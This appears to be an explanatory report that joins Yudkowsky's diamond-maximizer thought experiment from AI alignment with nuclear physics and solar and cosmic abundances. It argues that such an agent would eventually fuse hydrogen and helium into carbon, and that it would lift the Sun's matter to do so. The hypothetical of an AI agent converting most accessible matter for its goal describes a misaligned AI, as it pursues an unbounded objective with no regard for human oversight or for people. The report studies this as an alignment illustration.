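# Why a diamond maximizer would have to make carbon by nuclear fusion

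## The agent, its goal and the argument for fusion

A diamond maximizer is an imagined agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as is physically possible. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to give artificial agents the goals their designers intend. In *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed the open problem of specifying a program that, with practically unlimited computing power, would create "around as much diamond as is physically possible for an agent to create".

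Yudkowsky was concerned with the program, but the goal of making as much diamond as is "physically possible" also affects where the agent would have to get its carbon. Diamond is made of carbon, which is a small part of ordinary matter. Most of the rest is hydrogen and helium. To come close to the maximum, the agent would have to make carbon from lighter elements by nuclear fusion, at temperatures where diamond cannot exist and carbon nuclei cannot keep their electrons.

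### What counts as diamond

Yudkowsky defines the goal from the bottom up. A carbon atom is any nucleus of six protons and any number of neutrons that the strong force holds together. Such an atom counts as diamond when it has covalent bonds (bonds of shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. Call this test the diamond predicate. The utility of a whole history of the universe, which is the quantity the agent maximizes, is then the total "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend passing the test. Along the path of a single atom, that interval is the time that a clock travelling with the atom would show. In symbols:

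U = Σᵢ ∫ Dᵢ(τ) dτ

The index i runs over all carbon atoms, τ is time measured by a clock moving with the atom, and Dᵢ equals 1 while atom i satisfies the diamond predicate and 0 otherwise. One atom in a crystal for a billion years adds as much utility as a billion atoms in a crystal for one year.

The predicate is quite literal, so a small error in it would matter. Malcolm Ocean, a reader of the article, quoted a version that required "exactly three" carbon neighbours and asked whether the number should be four. Each atom in graphite has three, so the uncorrected formula would have described a graphite maximizer. The corrected formula still differs slightly from ordinary usage. It excludes atoms on the surface of a gemstone, which lack a neighbour on one side, and includes those in BC8, a predicted form of carbon. According to an article from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, LLNL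 (2024), BC8 atoms keep the same arrangement of four nearest neighbours as in diamond, although the crystal as a whole is different.

Yudkowsky leaves such finer points to the reader, as long as the definition has no unforeseen maximum at things that people would not recognize as diamond. These points don't affect the supply of raw material, because diamond and BC8 both need nuclei with six protons, and the number of neutrons can vary.

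### Why such a simple goal

Making diamond is a simpler goal than satisfying human values, so it helps show whether alignment is hard for reasons other than the complexity of those values. If nobody can write down a working diamond maximizer even with unlimited computing power, some of the difficulty must have another source. Yudkowsky lists several possible sources, including how an agent should reason about itself and about other agents. He develops ontology identification most fully. An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things in its model of the world, such as atoms, or nuclei and electrons. Ontology identification is the problem of tying a goal like "diamond" to a model whose ontology the designers cannot foresee.

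The companion article, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, comes closest to the physical question. Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose programmers knew about atoms but not about nuclei, and asks whether it would be an actual diamond maximizer, meaning "that most mass in the universe will be turned into carbon" and then arranged into diamonds. That standard requires transmutation, the change of one element into another, because most mass is not carbon. Yudkowsky gives no reaction, temperature or yield for this, and only remarks in passing that a realistic agent would think in terms of nuclear physics when it did nuclear engineering.

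Some readers doubted that the example isolates what Yudkowsky hoped it would. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was sceptical that the diamond problem is much easier than the problem people care about. A commenter on the companion article thought the difficulty was an artifact of the toy goal, which makes it tempting to write out a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it. These objections concern diamond as a stand-in for human values and do not address what an agent that had this goal and understood physics would do with the matter within its reach.

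### Bonds and nuclei

An atom has a small, dense nucleus with electrons around it. The nucleus consists of protons, which carry positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none; both are called nucleons. The number of protons determines the element: hydrogen has one, helium two and carbon six. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. For example, carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but leave every nucleus unchanged, so they cannot turn helium into carbon.

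Nuclear reactions change nuclei and involve much larger energies than chemical reactions. These energies are usually given in electronvolts. One electronvolt (eV) is the energy that an elementary charge gains when it is accelerated through one volt, or 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A keV is a thousand electronvolts and an MeV is a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Binding energy* defines the binding energy of a nucleus as the least energy needed to separate it into its protons and neutrons. When protons and neutrons regroup into more tightly bound nuclei, the difference in binding energy is released as kinetic energy and radiation. Fusion is a regrouping of this kind in which light nuclei join into heavier ones.

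Two fusion processes matter most for diamond. One fuses four hydrogen nuclei into a helium-4 nucleus, also known as an alpha particle, and releases 26.7 MeV. The other fuses three alpha particles into a carbon-12 nucleus and releases 7.27 MeV. Both figures come from Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*.

For comparison, the average single bond between two carbon atoms, the kind that holds a diamond together, has an energy of 346 kilojoules per mole, or about 3.6 eV per bond, according to the chemistry text *Properties of Covalent Bonds*. Each atom in diamond has four bonds and shares each of them with a neighbour, so there are two bonds per atom, or roughly 7.2 eV. *Nonorthogonal tight-binding model for hydrocarbons* (2009) gives a similar experimental figure of 7.35 eV per atom. In *Cohesion Energetics of Carbon Allotropes*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2014) computed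 7.50 eV from quantum mechanics, before a correction for the small vibration that atoms keep even at absolute zero.

Pulling one atom out of a diamond therefore takes 7.35 eV, while making its nucleus out of three alpha particles released 7.27 million eV, about 990,000 times as much. The similar digits are a coincidence, but the ratio is typical of nuclear and chemical processes. Rafelski and Steinmetz give the rule of thumb that each step of a chemical process involves a few electronvolts and each step of a nuclear process a million times more.

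This ratio both helps and hinders the diamond maximizer. Forming a single carbon nucleus by fusion releases enough energy to break nearly a million atoms of diamond apart, or to power a great deal of handling and sorting. But the conditions needed for fusion destroy crystals. Nuclei are positively charged, so they repel one another and fuse only if they tunnel through the repulsion, a quantum effect that becomes more likely the harder they collide. Rafelski and Steinmetz put the start of carbon production from helium at about 10⁸ kelvin. Multiplying that temperature by Boltzmann's constant gives a typical thermal energy of 8.6 keV, more than a thousand times the energy that holds an atom in a diamond. No atom in the hot region can therefore satisfy the diamond predicate while the carbon is forming.

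### Where chemistry stops working

In physics, an effective theory is accurate within a certain range of energies or sizes, called its domain of validity, and leaves out finer detail. The energy or length at which it stops being reliable is its cutoff. Brauner (2024), in *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry*, starts from Newton, who could treat planets as points because their insides hardly affect their orbits. Chemistry treats atomic nuclei in much the same way. The quantum mechanics of atoms and molecules depends on the masses and electric charges of the nuclei and, as Brauner puts it, "up to rare exceptions" not on their structure.

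*General aspects of effective field theories and few-body applications* (2016) explains that an effective theory fails once collisions are energetic enough to probe the structure it leaves out, and that the theory is more precise when the gap between the scale it describes and the scale of that structure is wider. Chemical and nuclear energies differ by a factor of a million, so chemistry is a very good effective theory, with a natural cutoff somewhere around an MeV.

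The cutoff is approximate. Because nuclei tunnel, fusion begins at thermal energies of a few keV, far below an MeV. Radioactivity, which Brauner names as an exception, needs no heat, so a carbon-14 nucleus can decay inside a cold diamond.

Chemical reactions do not change the number of nuclei of each element, so they cannot turn hydrogen into carbon. Cold hydrogen gas and cold diamond both lie within the domain of chemistry, but a diamond maximizer that starts with the gas has to leave that domain and return to it to make the diamond. This report uses the term "nuclear excursion" for the part of a plan that passes through nuclear reactions even though the goal is specified only in terms of crystals.

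### The argument

Yudkowsky's articles contain the goal without the reactions, and the fusion literature contains the reactions without the goal. Put together, they support an argument that neither states:

1. The goal grows with every added atom of diamond.
2. The carbon that already exists is a small part of the available matter, and chemistry cannot add to it.
3. Other matter can become carbon through nuclear reactions.
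4. The conversion is affordable: it costs less diamond than it yields.
5. Therefore the plan that produces the most diamond includes a nuclear excursion.

The goal has no upper limit because the utility function is a plain sum, in which the trillionth atom counts for as much as the first. If the goal were, say, a fixed tonnage of diamond, the argument would fail at this step.

Measurements show that carbon is scarce. Rafelski and Steinmetz, for example, put it at no more than 0.022 percent of the atoms in the Sun, or about one in 4,500. It is also well established that other matter can become carbon, at least for hydrogen and helium, since stars fuse hydrogen into helium and helium into carbon.

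The least secure premise is that the agent can spare the resources for fusion, because it covers several resources at once. Energy seems the smallest concern because both reactions release it, though the agent would still have to heat and confine the fuel. Fusion also takes time, and because the utility function counts how long each atom spends in diamond, an atom adds no utility while it is in a hot plasma.

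A rough calculation shows how much delay the agent could accept. Let N be the number of carbon atoms that exist already and T the span of time over which diamond can last. A plan confined to chemistry earns at most N × T. Suppose that fusion multiplies the carbon by a factor g but takes a time t, and suppose, pessimistically, that there is no diamond anywhere until it is finished. The plan with fusion then earns g × N × (T − t), which is the larger amount whenever

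t / T < 1 − 1/g

Fusion would be worthwhile if it doubled the supply of carbon and took less than half of the available time, or if it multiplied the supply a hundredfold and took less than 99 percent. A sensible plan would do better, because the agent could keep its existing carbon as diamond while it made more. The calculation leaves out fuel that the agent loses or burns past carbon into heavier elements, and it assumes the agent survives to finish the job.

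It follows from the premises that an agent must use fusion to maximize diamond, but not to make some diamond, or even a lot of it. Factories already press graphite into diamond without changing any nuclei. But a plan confined to chemistry can never put more atoms into diamond than there were carbon atoms at the start, however ingenious or patient the agent is. Under the premises, that limit is far below the maximum.

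How well the word "forced" fits depends on how much diamond the agent would forgo without fusion. If half of all matter were carbon, chemistry alone would yield about half of the greatest possible amount, and the need for fusion would be debatable. With carbon as rare as it is in the Sun, chemistry alone would leave almost all of the possible diamond unmade.

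## How much carbon exists and how much could be made

Carbon is scarce because the Big Bang left behind almost nothing but hydrogen and helium. Glowacki and Lee (2024) explain in *Cosmology with Fast Radio Bursts* that protons and neutrons fused into helium several minutes after the Big Bang, at about 10⁹ kelvin, and they put helium at 24.3 percent of the mass of ordinary matter. Almost all of the rest is hydrogen. Stars later made carbon, but they have so far converted only a small part of the hydrogen and helium.

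### The composition of the Sun

Atoms near the Sun's surface absorb light at particular wavelengths, and the strength of the resulting dark lines shows how common each element is. Astronomers report the result on a logarithmic scale that fixes hydrogen at 12. On this scale Amarsi and Grevesse (2026), in *Solar chemical composition*, recommend 8.47 ± 0.04 for carbon, which means about 295 carbon atoms for every million hydrogen atoms. They put hydrogen at 73.54 percent of the mass, so carbon's share of the mass follows from the ratio of the atomic weights:

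0.7354 × (12.010 / 1.008) × 10^(8.47 − 12) ≈ 0.0026

Carbon therefore makes up 0.26 percent of the mass of the Sun's outer layers and about one in 3,700 of their atoms. Rafelski and Steinmetz's figure gives a slightly lower proportion of atoms, one in 4,500.

The table compares these values with those in *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (Bergemann, Lodders and Palme, 2025). The same conversion gives the 2026 figures for individual elements from oxygen down.

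| Element | Percent of mass, 2026 compilation | Percent of mass, 2025 compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 73.54 | 73.9 |
| Helium | 25.06 | 24.5 |
| Oxygen | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Carbon | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Neon | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Iron | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Nitrogen | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Everything heavier than helium | 1.40 | 1.60 |

The two groups disagree about the heavier elements. Bergemann and colleagues favour the higher total partly because it fits better with sound waves and neutrinos from the solar interior. Amarsi and Grevesse doubt that changing the composition alone can fix the models of the interior. The gap for carbon is small, and the error bars overlap.

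Heavy elements have also been sinking slowly out of the Sun's surface layers since it formed, so the Sun as a whole is slightly richer in carbon than its surface. Amarsi and Grevesse's correction for this implies that the Sun began with about 0.27 percent carbon, while Bergemann and colleagues give 0.33 percent, with an uncertainty of nearly a quarter of that value.

### The carbon ceiling

Fusion, fission and radioactive decay regroup nucleons, and some of these reactions turn protons into neutrons or the reverse. No known reaction changes the total number of nucleons, counting antimatter nucleons as negative. The number of nucleons in a stock of matter, B, therefore limits how many carbon nuclei it can supply.

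The cheapest durable carbon nucleus is carbon-12, the lightest stable isotope. Carbon-11 needs one nucleon fewer and would satisfy the diamond predicate while it lasted, but half of any sample decays in about 20 minutes. Carbon-13 is stable but needs an extra nucleon, so a stock turned entirely into carbon-13 would yield about 8 percent fewer atoms. The largest lasting number of carbon atoms, the carbon ceiling, is therefore

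N_max = B / 12

Dividing by the number of carbon atoms already present, N_C, gives the gain factor:

g = B / (12 × N_C)

The agent could use energy to create new protons, but only together with antiprotons, which it would have to keep away from ordinary matter. Even at perfect efficiency, turning the whole Sun into carbon would release enough energy to create only about 0.3 percent more nucleons.

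*The Cosmic Baryon and Metal Cycles* (2020) puts dark matter at 23 percent of the content of the universe and ordinary matter at 4 percent. But no known reaction turns dark matter into nucleons, so it does not raise the limit either.

### The inventory for one solar mass

The Sun has a mass of 1.99 × 10³⁰ kg. With the 2026 surface abundances, a solar mass of matter contains 5.1 × 10²⁷ kg of carbon, about 860 times the mass of the Earth. It also contains about 1.19 × 10⁵⁷ nucleons. A carbon-12 nucleus has twelve nucleons, so fusing all of this matter into carbon-12 would make 9.9 × 10⁵⁵ atoms with a mass of 1.98 × 10³⁰ kg, about 385 times the mass of carbon already there.

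The final mass is slightly below the starting mass because fusion releases energy. Twelve hydrogen atoms have a mass of 12.094 atomic mass units and one carbon-12 atom has exactly 12, so 0.78 percent of the mass is lost. Fusing helium into carbon loses only 0.065 percent. For the whole solar mass, the loss is about 1.2 × 10²⁸ kg, more than twice the mass of the carbon present at the start.

The figure of 385 could be anywhere from 350 to 420 within Amarsi and Grevesse's error bar for carbon. Bergemann and colleagues' abundances give about 350, with a range of 280 to 430. Using the composition at the Sun's formation lowers the two estimates to about 360 and 300. A round figure of 400 corresponds to a carbon share of 0.25 percent. At any of these values, a plan limited to chemistry would reach less than half a percent of the ceiling.

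The planets hardly affect the total. Together they have about 450 times the mass of the Earth, so even if they were pure carbon, they would hold only about half as much carbon as the Sun does now, and they actually hold far less. The Earth's carbon is hard to measure because much of it may be in the core, and the composition of the giant planets' interiors is also uncertain, so the next table uses assumed carbon fractions for both. For the giants, these range from the Sun's fraction to ten times that.

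| Stock | Carbon it holds or could yield (kg) | Percent of the ceiling for one solar mass |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, if 0.1 percent carbon | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.0000003 |
| Giant planets, if 0.26 to 2.6 percent carbon | 7 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ | 0.0004 to 0.004 |
| Sun: carbon already present | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 0.26 |
| Sun: other elements heavier than helium | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 |
| Sun: helium | 5.0 × 10²⁹ | 25 |
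| Sun: hydrogen | 1.45 × 10³⁰ | 73 |

Helium is the obvious place to start, since three helium nuclei contain the six protons and six neutrons of a carbon nucleus. Converting all the helium would yield about 97 times the carbon now present, far more than chemistry could supply but only a quarter of the maximum. Hydrogen would yield almost three times as much carbon as the helium, so the agent would have to fuse it too.

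### Where ordinary matter is now

Most ordinary matter is outside stars. In a 2004 survey described by Glowacki and Lee, Fukugita and Peebles placed only 6 to 7 percent of ordinary matter in stars and 4 to 5 percent in the hot gas of galaxy clusters. Astronomers expected to find the rest around and between galaxies, but much of that gas was too thin to detect. They called this the missing baryon problem, after the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons.

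Fast radio bursts, which are flashes of radio waves from distant galaxies that last about a millisecond, made it possible to measure the gas. Free electrons along the way delay low frequencies more than high ones, so astronomers can use the spread in arrival times to work out how many electrons the burst has passed. They can then convert electrons to nucleons, because fully ionized gas that is three-quarters hydrogen and one-quarter helium by mass has seven free electrons for every eight nucleons. The method needs bursts whose distance is known, and by 2025 astronomers had traced about 120 of them to a host galaxy.

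Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining the Baryon Fraction in Extragalactic Diffuse Ionized Gas*, started with 124 of these bursts and kept 120. They concluded that more than 90 percent of ordinary matter is diffuse ionized gas outside stars and cold clouds. Their fits favored values near the physical limit of 100 percent, with lower bounds of about 97 or 98 percent depending on how much of the delay they assigned to the Milky Way's halo. When they also let the host galaxies' contribution vary, the lower bounds fell to about 95 percent.

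Other analyses from the same year point the same way:

- Liam Connor and colleagues combined 39 newly located bursts with 30 earlier ones and found 94 ± 5 percent, as Liu and colleagues report. Caltech's *missing matter in universe found* presents that study as the first to detect and account for all the missing matter.
- Lemos (2025), in *Estimating the baryon fraction in the IGM*, used 107 bursts and found about 99 percent, with an error of 1 point upward and 7 downward. When the fraction could change over cosmic time, the downward error grew to more than 20 points.
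- Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmic baryon census with fast radio bursts and gravitational waves*, combined 104 bursts with 47 gravitational-wave events, which supply an independent distance scale. They put ordinary matter at 4.88 ± 0.64 percent of the critical density, in agreement with measurements of the early universe.

Zhang and colleagues also report a diffuse share of 90 ± 4 percent, but this result adds little evidence because their analysis allowed only values between 84 and 96 percent. An even spread over that range would give 90 ± 3.5. The studies also do not confirm one another independently, since they use largely the same bursts. The highest values are hard to reconcile with Fukugita and Peebles's estimate for stars, because a diffuse share of 99 percent would leave only 1 percent for everything inside galaxies. A share of about nine-tenths seems reasonable and agrees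 with *The Cosmic Baryon and Metal Cycles*, which puts more than 90 percent of ordinary matter in gas.

Astronomers now disagree less about how much ordinary matter exists than about where it is. *The DSA/Chronoscope fast radio burst survey* (2026) treats the missing baryon problem as resolved, but *Signatures of Suppressed Matter Clustering revealed by Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) finds more gas in groups and clusters of galaxies than X-ray observations imply, at a modest significance of 1.9 standard deviations. Where the gas is affects how hard it would be to collect, because gravity holds gas together in a galaxy group but not in intergalactic space.

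Most of the potential diamond in the universe is in the matter that is hardest to gather. The measured average density of ordinary matter is roughly one nucleon per four cubic metres, so making a single carbon atom would use up all the ordinary matter in 40 to 50 cubic metres of space.

### The gain factor outside the Sun

Thin gas is poorer in carbon than the Sun, so its gain factor is higher. *Metallicity of the intergalactic medium using pixel statistics. II* reports that intergalactic gas at redshift 3, when the universe was about two billion years old, had a carbon-to-hydrogen ratio about 1/630 of the Sun's. The gain factor for such gas is around 200,000.

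Gas today contains more carbon, and three published figures allow a rough estimate of the current average. Stars hold 6 to 7 percent of ordinary matter. *Cosmic Star Formation History* (2014) reports that nearby stars have on average 1.04 ± 0.14 times the Sun's share of elements heavier than helium. *A Global Census of Metals in the Universe* (2024) reports that stars contain about 31 percent of the expected total mass of these elements, with an error range of 23 to 51 percent. Together these figures imply that ordinary matter has on average about a fifth of the Sun's share. If carbon follows the other heavy elements, the gain factor is about 1,800, though the error on the 31 percent alone allows anything from 1,300 to 2,900.

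This estimate probably misses a large stock of carbon. White dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars like the Sun, are mostly carbon and oxygen, and measurements of the surfaces of stars that are still fusing do not include them. If white dwarfs make up between 0.5 and 1 percent of ordinary matter and two-fifths of their mass is carbon, they would hold several times as much carbon as all the gas and fusing stars combined, and the cosmic gain factor would fall to between 200 and 400. That is close to the solar value, but for a different reason, since the stars that became white dwarfs made most of this carbon themselves by fusing helium.

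### The order in which the agent would use its sources

Yudkowsky's goal does not specify which carbon to use first, but an agent that starts on a planet like the Earth would probably begin with the carbon that takes the fewest resources to obtain and then move on to harder sources.

A diamond maximizer would use planetary carbon first because it is nearby and already separate from most of the hydrogen and helium, and because a planet's gravity is weak. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth for good takes about 63 million joules, while lifting it off the Sun takes about 190 billion, some 3,000 times as much.

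The next source is the carbon already in the Sun. To reach it, the agent would need star lifting, the removal of matter from a star, which is so far only a concept. Proposals usually involve heating the surface or using magnetic fields to drive gas outward. Lifting gas from the Sun's surface takes about 2 keV per nucleon. Since the gas contains only one carbon atom for every 4,600 nucleons, obtaining each carbon atom takes about 9 MeV, slightly more than the triple-alpha process releases when it makes one. Removing the whole Sun would take roughly 4 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 30 million years.

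Transmutation would come last, after the agent had sorted the carbon out of solar gas. It would then have a vast stock of hydrogen and helium that it had already lifted from the Sun. Turning the same 4,600 nucleons into carbon would yield about 385 atoms instead of one. It would also release about 25,000 MeV, before losses to neutrinos, compared with the 9 MeV needed to lift them. An agent able to lift a star's gas and run the reactions would therefore have little reason to discard the hydrogen and helium.

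The claim about fusion needs the word "eventually" because of this order. A diamond maximizer could spend thousands or millions of years on mining and gas separation before it used any nuclear reactions.

Distance and speed limit how much matter an agent can collect, and the expansion of the universe carries remote galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. These limits do not change the gain factor as long as the composition of the matter stays the same, because the carbon already present and the carbon ceiling both grow in proportion to the amount of matter. An agent with one Sun-like star could make about 2 × 10³⁰ kg of carbon and an agent with a hundred could make about 2 × 10³² kg, with a gain factor of 385 in both cases. An agent confined to the Earth, however, would have very little hydrogen or helium and would need to make carbon from heavier nuclei such as oxygen and iron.

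## Fusing hydrogen and helium into carbon

Three helium nuclei together have the right number of protons and neutrons for one carbon nucleus, but hydrogen has almost no neutrons. To make carbon from hydrogen, a diamond maximizer would first have to fuse twelve protons into three helium nuclei, converting six of the protons into neutrons.

Most of the energy comes from fusing hydrogen into helium. Making three helium nuclei releases 80 MeV (26.7 MeV each), while fusing them into carbon adds only 7.27 MeV. Hydrogen also fuses at lower temperatures than helium, but this can be very slow because some protons must turn into neutrons.

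### The proton-proton chain

The Sun makes nearly all of its helium through the proton-proton chain. The main branch has three reactions:

| Reaction | Force that limits it | S-factor (MeV barn) | Energy released (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| proton + proton → deuteron + positron + neutrino | weak | 4.09 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.44 |
| deuteron + proton → helium-3 + gamma ray | electromagnetic | 2.03 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.49 |
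| helium-3 + helium-3 → helium-4 + two protons | strong | 5.21 | 12.86 |

A deuteron is a proton bound to a neutron, and a positron is the antiparticle of an electron. The 1.44 MeV includes the energy released when the positron meets an electron and both disappear. Making each helium-4 nucleus takes two helium-3 nuclei, so the first two reactions happen twice, bringing the total energy released to 26.7 MeV.

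The S-factors come from *Solar fusion III* (2024), a review of the reactions that burn hydrogen in stars. An S-factor measures how readily two nuclei react, with the effect of their electrical repulsion divided out. The S-factor for the fusion of two protons is about 5 × 10¹⁷ times smaller than that of the reaction that follows it. Fusion of two protons is too rare to detect in a laboratory, so its S-factor comes from theory.

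The reaction is rare because two protons cannot form a bound nucleus. They stay together only if one of them turns into a neutron during the collision, which lasts about 10⁻²¹ seconds. Only the weak force can cause that change, and it almost never acts so quickly.

The rate formula in *Solar fusion III* can be used to calculate how long an average proton would take to fuse with another. In gas of the Sun's surface composition at 100 grams per cubic centimetre and 15.7 million kelvin, the temperature of the Sun's centre, it would take more than 4 billion years. Heating the gas to 10⁸ kelvin would shorten this to about 25 million years, but the agent has a much faster option.

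### The CNO cycle

The carbon-nitrogen-oxygen cycle, or CNO cycle, makes helium by adding protons one at a time to a heavier nucleus:

1. Carbon-12 captures a proton and becomes nitrogen-13.
2. Nitrogen-13 decays to carbon-13, with a half-life of about 10 minutes.
3. Carbon-13 captures a proton and becomes nitrogen-14.
4. Nitrogen-14 captures a proton and becomes oxygen-15.
5. Oxygen-15 decays to nitrogen-15, with a half-life of about 2 minutes.
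6. Nitrogen-15 captures a proton and splits into carbon-12 and helium-4.

Four protons go in, one helium nucleus comes out, and the carbon-12 is back where it started. It acts as a catalyst.

The cycle also has to turn two protons into neutrons, which the weak force does when nitrogen-13 and oxygen-15 decay. These nuclei last for minutes, so the change does not have to happen during a collision. The cycle's speed therefore depends mainly on how fast protons can get through the electrical repulsion of nuclei with six or seven protons. At the temperature of the Sun's centre, this repulsion slows the cycle so much that it supplies only about 1 percent of the energy, but it matters much less in hotter gas.

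The reactions run at different speeds, which is a problem for a diamond maximizer. Proton capture by nitrogen-14 is by far the slowest, so nitrogen-14 accumulates. Gontcharov, Kudashov and colleagues (2026) call this reaction the bottleneck of the cycle in *Isochrone fitting of Galactic globular clusters*. Once the cycle reaches a steady state, the same number of nuclei must pass through each reaction per second, and the S-factors then imply about 250 nitrogen-14 nuclei for every carbon-12 nucleus at 20 million kelvin. At 10⁸ kelvin the ratio is still nearly 30 to 1.

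The cycle converts carbon, nitrogen and oxygen into one another without changing their total number, as *Solar fusion III* points out, so most of the nitrogen that builds up was originally carbon. If the agent burned solar gas as it found it, it would turn nearly all of the gas's carbon into nitrogen. Later, in hot helium, the nitrogen-14 would capture alpha particles and become oxygen-18 and then neon-22.

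An agent should therefore remove the existing carbon before it fuses the hydrogen. That carbon is only 0.26 percent of the carbon ceiling, but it is the most that chemistry alone could supply, and an agent that has just lifted and sorted the gas can keep it with little extra work.

The agent could remove the carbon and still run the cycle, because nitrogen can start it just as well. Solar gas has one nitrogen nucleus for roughly every 15,000 hydrogen nuclei. At 10⁸ kelvin and 100 grams per cubic centimetre, that nitrogen alone would burn most of the hydrogen in a few years, compared with tens of millions of years for the proton-proton chain. The agent could then separate out the nitrogen and use it again.

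The maximizer would also have to finish fusing the hydrogen into helium before it made carbon from the helium, because leftover hydrogen would start turning the new carbon into nitrogen. At 10⁸ kelvin, with hydrogen at 100 grams per cubic centimetre, a carbon-12 nucleus captures a proton after about nine minutes on average.

### From helium to carbon

Building carbon from helium one particle at a time fails because no nucleus with five or eight nucleons is stable. Helium-4 plus a proton makes lithium-5, which decays in less than 10⁻²¹ seconds. Two helium-4 nuclei make beryllium-8, which has a half-life of 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds.

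Beryllium-8 is short-lived, but it lasts about ten thousand times longer than two alpha particles take to fly past each other. That is long enough for a third alpha particle to hit it now and then. The triple-alpha process then runs as follows:

1. Two alpha particles collide and form beryllium-8. Its energy is 0.092 MeV higher than that of the separate particles, so the collision has to supply the difference.
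2. A third alpha particle joins the beryllium-8 before it breaks up. This takes another 0.288 MeV and produces carbon-12 in an excited state, the Hoyle state, which is 7.654 MeV above the ground state.
3. The Hoyle state nearly always breaks up into three alpha particles again. About once in every 2,400 times, it gives off its energy as radiation and becomes stable carbon-12.

*Search for the Efimov state near the 3α threshold* (Baishya, Santra and colleagues, 2025) lists the two collision energies, which add up to 0.38 MeV. The nucleus takes in 0.38 MeV of heat and gives out 7.65 MeV, so the net release is 7.27 MeV.

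In a successful decay, the nucleus usually emits a 3.21 MeV gamma ray, which takes it to another excited state, and then a 4.44 MeV gamma ray, which takes it to the ground state. It cannot drop to the ground state by emitting a single gamma ray, because a gamma ray must carry away angular momentum and the initial state and the ground state both have none. In about 1.5 percent of successful decays, the nucleus emits an electron and a positron instead.

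### How Hoyle predicted the state

In the early 1950s, physicists knew about beryllium-8 but not about the excited state of carbon that makes the process work. Edwin Salpeter calculated that stars could burn helium through beryllium-8 only at 2 × 10⁸ kelvin or more. Other work suggested that the cores of red giants, the swollen stars where this should happen, were only about half as hot.

Fred Hoyle reasoned that stars must make carbon efficiently, because it is fairly common compared with other heavy elements. In 1953 he worked out that they could if carbon-12 had an excited state at about 7.68 MeV, just above the combined energy of a beryllium-8 nucleus and an alpha particle. A collision at the right energy would then form the excited nucleus far more often, an effect known as a resonance.

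Hoyle took the prediction to William Fowler's laboratory at Caltech, where physicists were doubtful. Ward Whaling and others there found the state within months, at about 7.65 MeV. They fired deuterons at nitrogen-14, which made carbon-12 and an alpha particle (Kibédi, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2020, *The radiative width of the Hoyle state from γ-ray spectroscopy*). Some of the alpha particles came out with too little energy because the rest had gone into exciting the carbon.

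The resonance speeds up the triple-alpha process by a factor of about ten million, according to *Evidence against the Efimov effect in 12C from spectroscopy and astrophysics* (Bishop, Rogachev and colleagues, 2020).

### The rate

Almost every nucleus in the Hoyle state breaks up again, so these nuclei form and break up at very nearly the same rate. This makes the rate of carbon production easy to calculate. Thermal equilibrium fixes the number of nuclei in the Hoyle state at any moment, and the rate at which they radiate determines how much carbon forms.

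Let n be the number of alpha particles per unit volume and m the mass of one. At temperature T, each has a typical quantum wavelength

λ = h / √(2πmkT)

where h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. The number of Hoyle-state nuclei per unit volume in equilibrium is

n* = 3^(3/2) × n³ × λ⁶ × exp(−Q/kT)

Q is the 0.38 MeV that the three particles must supply. The factor n³ appears because three particles have to meet. The exponential lowers the rate, as usual for a state that takes more energy than the heat readily provides. The factor 3^(3/2) appears because the carbon nucleus is three times as heavy as an alpha particle.

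Physicists express the rate of a decay as an energy, called its width. The radiative width Γ of the Hoyle state covers only the decays that produce stable carbon. Dividing it by ħ, which is h/2π, gives the number of such decays per second for each nucleus in the state. The number of carbon nuclei formed per unit volume per second is therefore

r = n* × Γ/ħ

Since λ⁶ is proportional to T⁻³, the rate depends on the conditions as

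r ∝ n³ × T⁻³ × exp(−Q/kT) × Γ

Gontcharov and colleagues give the same dependence on temperature and width.

Pure helium at 10⁸ kelvin and 10⁴ grams per cubic centimetre contains one beryllium-8 nucleus for about every 15 billion alpha particles. On average, 17 tonnes of this helium, which would fill 1.7 litres, contains one carbon-12 nucleus in the Hoyle state. With a radiative width of 0.0033 eV, those 17 tonnes would produce about 5 × 10¹² carbon nuclei, or a ten-billionth of a gram, per second.

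### Why temperature matters so much

Textbooks often say that the rate rises as about the fortieth power of the temperature. This follows from the formula. Taking logarithms and differentiating at fixed density gives

d(ln r) / d(ln T) = Q/kT − 3

At 10⁸ kelvin, kT is 8.6 keV, so Q/kT is 44 and the exponent is 41. A 1 percent rise in temperature makes the process about 50 percent faster, and a 10 percent rise makes it about 40 times faster. Most alpha particles have far too little energy to reach the Hoyle state, so the rate depends on the few that are much faster than average, and their number rises steeply with temperature.

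The exponent falls as the temperature rises, from 19 at 2 × 10⁸ kelvin to 1.4 at 10⁹ kelvin. It reaches zero at about 1.5 × 10⁹ kelvin. Above that temperature, the T⁻³ factor dominates and further heating slows this route. According to *A saga on the γ-decay branching ratio of the Hoyle state* (Paulsen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the Hoyle state controls the rate between 10⁸ and 2 × 10⁹ kelvin. Below that range, three alpha particles mostly fuse directly, without passing through the resonance. Above it, other excited states contribute and the rate is much less certain.

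### How long the burning takes

Each reaction uses up three alpha particles, so pure helium would last for n/3r if it kept burning at its initial rate. The table gives this time for a range of temperatures and densities. The calculation uses a radiative width of 0.00329 eV, which Gontcharov and colleagues derived in 2026, and leaves out the effect of electrons on the repulsion between nuclei.

| Temperature (K) | Exponent of T | At 10³ g/cm³ | At 10⁴ g/cm³ | At 10⁵ g/cm³ |
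|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10⁸ | 41 | 540 billion years | 5.4 billion years | 54 million years |
| 1.2 × 10⁸ | 34 | 600 million years | 6 million years | 60,000 years |
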